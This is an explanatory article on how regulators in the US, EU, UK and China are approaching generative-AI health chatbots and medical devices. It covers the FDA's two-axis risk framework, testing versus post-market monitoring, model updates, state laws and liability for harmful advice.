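These rules suit software that does one thing predictably, but a chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently another time. In an August 2026 discussion paper, introduced on the page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for advice on regulating such products. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that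 formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most don't use generative AI. A later MedTech Dive article says that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that the FDA cleared a language-model function from a company called UpDoc in December 2025. The later article and Innolitics could both be right if UpDoc's product isn't on sale yet. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a chatbot that chose a treatment itself.

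#### Two measures of risk

The paper suggests judging each function on two axes: what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis. The first two examples in the table are the FDA's, and the other two are modelled on Utah's prescribing trial.

| What the software does | Example |
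|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Informs and directs action | Strongly recommends emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Renews a prescription that a physician checks |
| Acts alone | Renews a prescription that nobody checks |

Risk generally rises down the table, but the second axis can outweigh the first. Innolitics ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low risk and advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose as high risk, even though both are only information. Similarly, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat may carry less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

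The four positions don't distinguish review before an action from review after it, which can come too late if a patient has already taken a tablet. The paper comes closer to this distinction in its proposed tests for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. Innolitics reports that these tests would look for human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

Covington points out that the framework leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each position would need, and how the positions relate to the three existing classes. A developer could place a product on both axes and still not know what to submit.

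#### Software that talks to patients

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it gets more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it never uses the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. It is sensible to judge advice by its substance in this way, because someone who reads "a second tablet is safe for you, but talk to your doctor" at midnight is likely to take the tablet before talking to a doctor.

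A conversation can also move from general information to treatment advice. For example, a man might ask a chatbot what beta-blockers do, then mention that he feels dizzy, then ask whether to skip tonight's dose. A company that tested only opening questions would miss the riskier final answer, so the FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations as a whole.

The FDA may rank functions for patients higher on the consequences axis because patients often can't tell when an output is wrong. It is considering the same for measurements and signal processing, even when the software only displays a result. This is in tension with the wellness policy, which lets a wristband show an estimated blood pressure without FDA review even though the wearer can't check the number either. The paper covers only generative AI in medical devices, so it wouldn't change how the FDA treats the wristband.

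For tools that send people to care, the FDA counts both under-triage and over-triage as errors. The proposed tests would repeat and rephrase questions, and would measure how soon a tool escalates as a patient gets worse and whether it gives too much reassurance. Problems of this kind in ChatGPT Health were found only because outside researchers tested for them in the Mount Sinai study. The FDA's approach would require the company to test for them before selling the tool.

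### Testing before the sale or monitoring after it

The FDA compares its proposed tests to the way doctors qualify, by sitting exams and then practising under supervision rather than being tested on every possible patient. A generative AI device would first go through benchmarking on a large set of test cases, with pass marks fixed in advance. It would then go through clinical confirmation in conditions closer to real use. Clinical confirmation could use past patient messages, actors, or "shadow deployment", in which the software produces answers that don't affect care. Only some devices would need a prospective study. The company would test the finished product as users will see it, because a model that does well alone can do badly inside an app with poor instructions.

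The most contested question the FDA asks is whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before the sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before the sale tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The company has a commercial interest, but its point about unpredicted failures is good. When Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with real users, the results were much worse than when the models received complete cases.

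Monitoring finds errors after they have reached someone. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000 and has 100,000 conversations a day. Clinicians would need to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. At 300 a day, that would take 20 days, during which the chatbot would give dangerous advice in about 1,000 conversations. They could have read 6,000 test conversations before launch instead, when an error would have harmed nobody.

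Test conversations are never quite like real ones, so a company needs to review both. Launching gradually helps more than either review alone. If the product handled 1,000 conversations a day instead of 100,000, clinicians reading 300 a day would still need 20 days to find the problem, but only about ten people would have received dangerous advice by then.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade. The agency has offered something similar to other device makers and has been reluctant to follow through. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

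#### When the model changes

Many health chatbots run on a model from another company, which may update it without the app maker's involvement. The FDA would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for showing that it is still safe. It also suggests that model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models, such as known failures and promises to announce updates. Device makers could cite this information. Developers may have little reason to file it unless their customers demand it.

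Repeating the benchmark after each update would reveal a large decline but could miss a moderate one. Suppose an update cuts the share of emergencies that a chatbot recognises from 90% to 80%. If the company tested the chatbot on 50 emergencies before the update and a different 50 after, it would expect 45 correct answers and then 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each set, it would expect 360 and then 320, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Using the same cases both times would also help, as long as the model hasn't learned them.

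Change control plans may not solve this, because a company has to describe its changes in advance and can't describe an update that another company hasn't designed yet. Congress may change the rules. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and would specify which AI health products the agency oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Cassidy is taking comments until 1 December 2026.

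### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups mostly accepted the two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports them as a way to organise risk but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that isn't legally a device from the framework. The second request matters most for consumer chatbots, many of which claim not to diagnose or treat anything.

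The telehealth industry also endorsed the FDA's two-axis proposal. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm, wants the FDA to compare a tool with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In a rural area, the patient may wait months or get no care at all.

This is a fair comparison for those patients, but people who have a doctor will also use the tool. Suppose the tool recognises 60% of emergencies and a doctor recognises 90%. The tool then catches 60 more of every 100 emergencies among people who would otherwise get no care, but misses 30 more of every 100 among people who use it instead of a doctor. It does more good than harm unless more than two-thirds of the emergencies are in people who would otherwise have seen the doctor. The FDA would therefore need to know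 who uses a tool and what care they would otherwise get. Being better than no care is also a low standard if the company could cheaply build something better.

Doctors and hospitals were more concerned with responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups would obviously benefit, but their argument is sound on testing and updates, because a doctor who sees one answer at a time can't detect that a model's error rate has doubled.

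In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position on lawsuits. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, and that it wants laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation.

Protecting doctors who reject the software's advice should make their review more independent, since a doctor who could be sued for overruling the software has a reason to approve whatever it recommends. Moving all liability to the vendor could have the opposite effect, because a doctor who can't be held liable for approving a bad answer has less reason to look for one. The AMA's framework, published in October, offers a better rule. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance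 Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, a doctor with the full record and ten minutes to read it would bear some responsibility, while one who had to approve 200 answers an hour would bear very little.

### State laws

US states have moved faster than the FDA, mainly on mental health. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and a professional must review and approve any treatment plan it writes before the plan is used. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

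The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company can therefore sell much the same chatbot under the label "wellbeing companion", and someone with depression may use it as they would a therapy chatbot. Federal law has a similar gap. The FDA treats a digital product intended to treat a psychiatric condition as a medical device, but Mondaq notes that consumers may not be able to tell such products from wellness apps.

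California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, regulates conversations rather than product labels. Since January 2026, it has applied to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. New York also requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

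None of this requires a human to read the conversation or ensures that the software recognises a crisis. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That count excludes people in crisis whom the software missed, so the state would learn more if it also required random checks of conversations that produced no referral.

States can also enforce their existing licensing laws, as Pennsylvania did through its medical board in 2026. Licensing law works well against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, because the claim itself can be illegal and the state doesn't have to prove harm. It is less useful against a chatbot that says it is software and then gives bad advice.

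### Europe, the UK and China

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa medical device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it goes on sale. The rule has no equivalent of the US exemption for clinical decision support software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

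The EU's AI Act (2024) adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve each output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people, but this duty doesn't apply to a person using an app for private purposes. Unless the company itself provides that oversight, the patient may be the only person able to stop the software.

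That duty is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already covered. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in the latter group.

Great Britain kept an older system after leaving the EU. Its 2002 regulations placed much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own products compliant. The government has long planned to move riskier software into a higher class. Since June 2025, Great Britain has also required manufacturers to monitor their devices actively and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died.

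In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation, and the company would have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The South China Morning Post reported that rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026, but the draft doesn't establish whether the final version kept either duty. A takeover would bring human help much sooner than an alert that waits up to an hour for review, but it would need trained staff throughout the night. Contacting a guardian is dangerous if the user fears the guardian.

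### Who is liable when no clinician looked?

Suppose an app tells a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, that he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and he is hospitalized with a stomach bleed. No clinician saw the advice, so there is no reviewing doctor to sue for malpractice.

The app company is the most likely defendant because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and could have added a check for drug interactions. The model's developer might share the blame if it knew about the error or if an update caused it. The company may argue that its terms said the app wasn't for medical advice, or that the man ignored a warning on the ibuprofen packet. Under the AMA's four criteria, the company still bears the most responsibility, because it had the most control over the answer and the best chance of preventing it.

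Lawsuits filed in 2026 over medication advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave raise this kind of question in court. The plaintiffs have to prove their allegations. In a negligence case, they would need to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the user harm. In a product liability case, they would argue that the chatbot had a defective design or inadequate warnings.

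Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The man with the sore knee might have taken ibuprofen anyway. His lawyers would want the full conversation, to show that he asked about warfarin and changed his mind after the reply. They would also want to know which version of the model answered, because the company may have replaced it by the time of the trial.

Companies can also argue that a chatbot's answer is speech, like a passage in a book, and that product liability doesn't apply to it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the product liability claims at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court didn't make a final ruling on the question.

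The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective, which would help a patient who can't see how the model works.

FDA review also affects liability, though not always in the patient's favour. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Clearance through the 510(k) route generally doesn't give companies this protection, and the wellness policy doesn't either. A company whose product falls outside FDA regulation therefore avoids the expense of review but can still be sued.

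### Harm that nobody reports

Lawsuits reveal only the cases in which someone connected an injury to a chatbot and found a lawyer. Abbott reported serious injuries linked to its glucose sensors, but a company has no duty to report such injuries if its chatbot isn't a medical device. A lack of reports therefore isn't evidence that the chatbot's advice is safe.

Even with a reporting system, most cases could go unreported. Suppose chatbot advice contributes to 1,000 serious injuries in a year. If 30% of the patients mention the chatbot to a doctor, half of those doctors write it down, and 10% of those send a report, the authorities receive 15 reports. These percentages are invented, but cases can be lost at each step. A patient may be unconscious or too embarrassed to mention the chatbot, and an emergency doctor treating a stomach bleed has little reason to ask where the patient got advice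 about ibuprofen.

The first remedy is a single channel that accepts reports about any AI health advice and leaves the regulator to decide whether the chatbot is a medical device. Britain's Yellow Card scheme and the FDA both accept reports about medical devices from the public, but users can't be expected to know whether a chatbot legally counts as one. Chatbots could include a "this advice caused harm" button that saves the conversation and the model version, and sends them to that channel with the user's consent.

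Hospitals could add a question about AI advice to the records they already keep for overdoses and medication errors. This would capture cases that patients would never report themselves. A regulator could start with a few emergency departments, where staff would ask every overdose or medication-error patient the question for a month, to measure what share of these cases involved AI advice.

Companies should also have to report injuries, since they have the conversation records. A user who writes "I took the dose you suggested and now I'm in hospital" has told the company about a possible serious injury. The company could search for such messages, have a clinician confirm them and report them within 30 days, as device makers do. It should also publish the number of health conversations, because 50 injuries in 100,000 conversations is a much higher rate than 50 in a billion.
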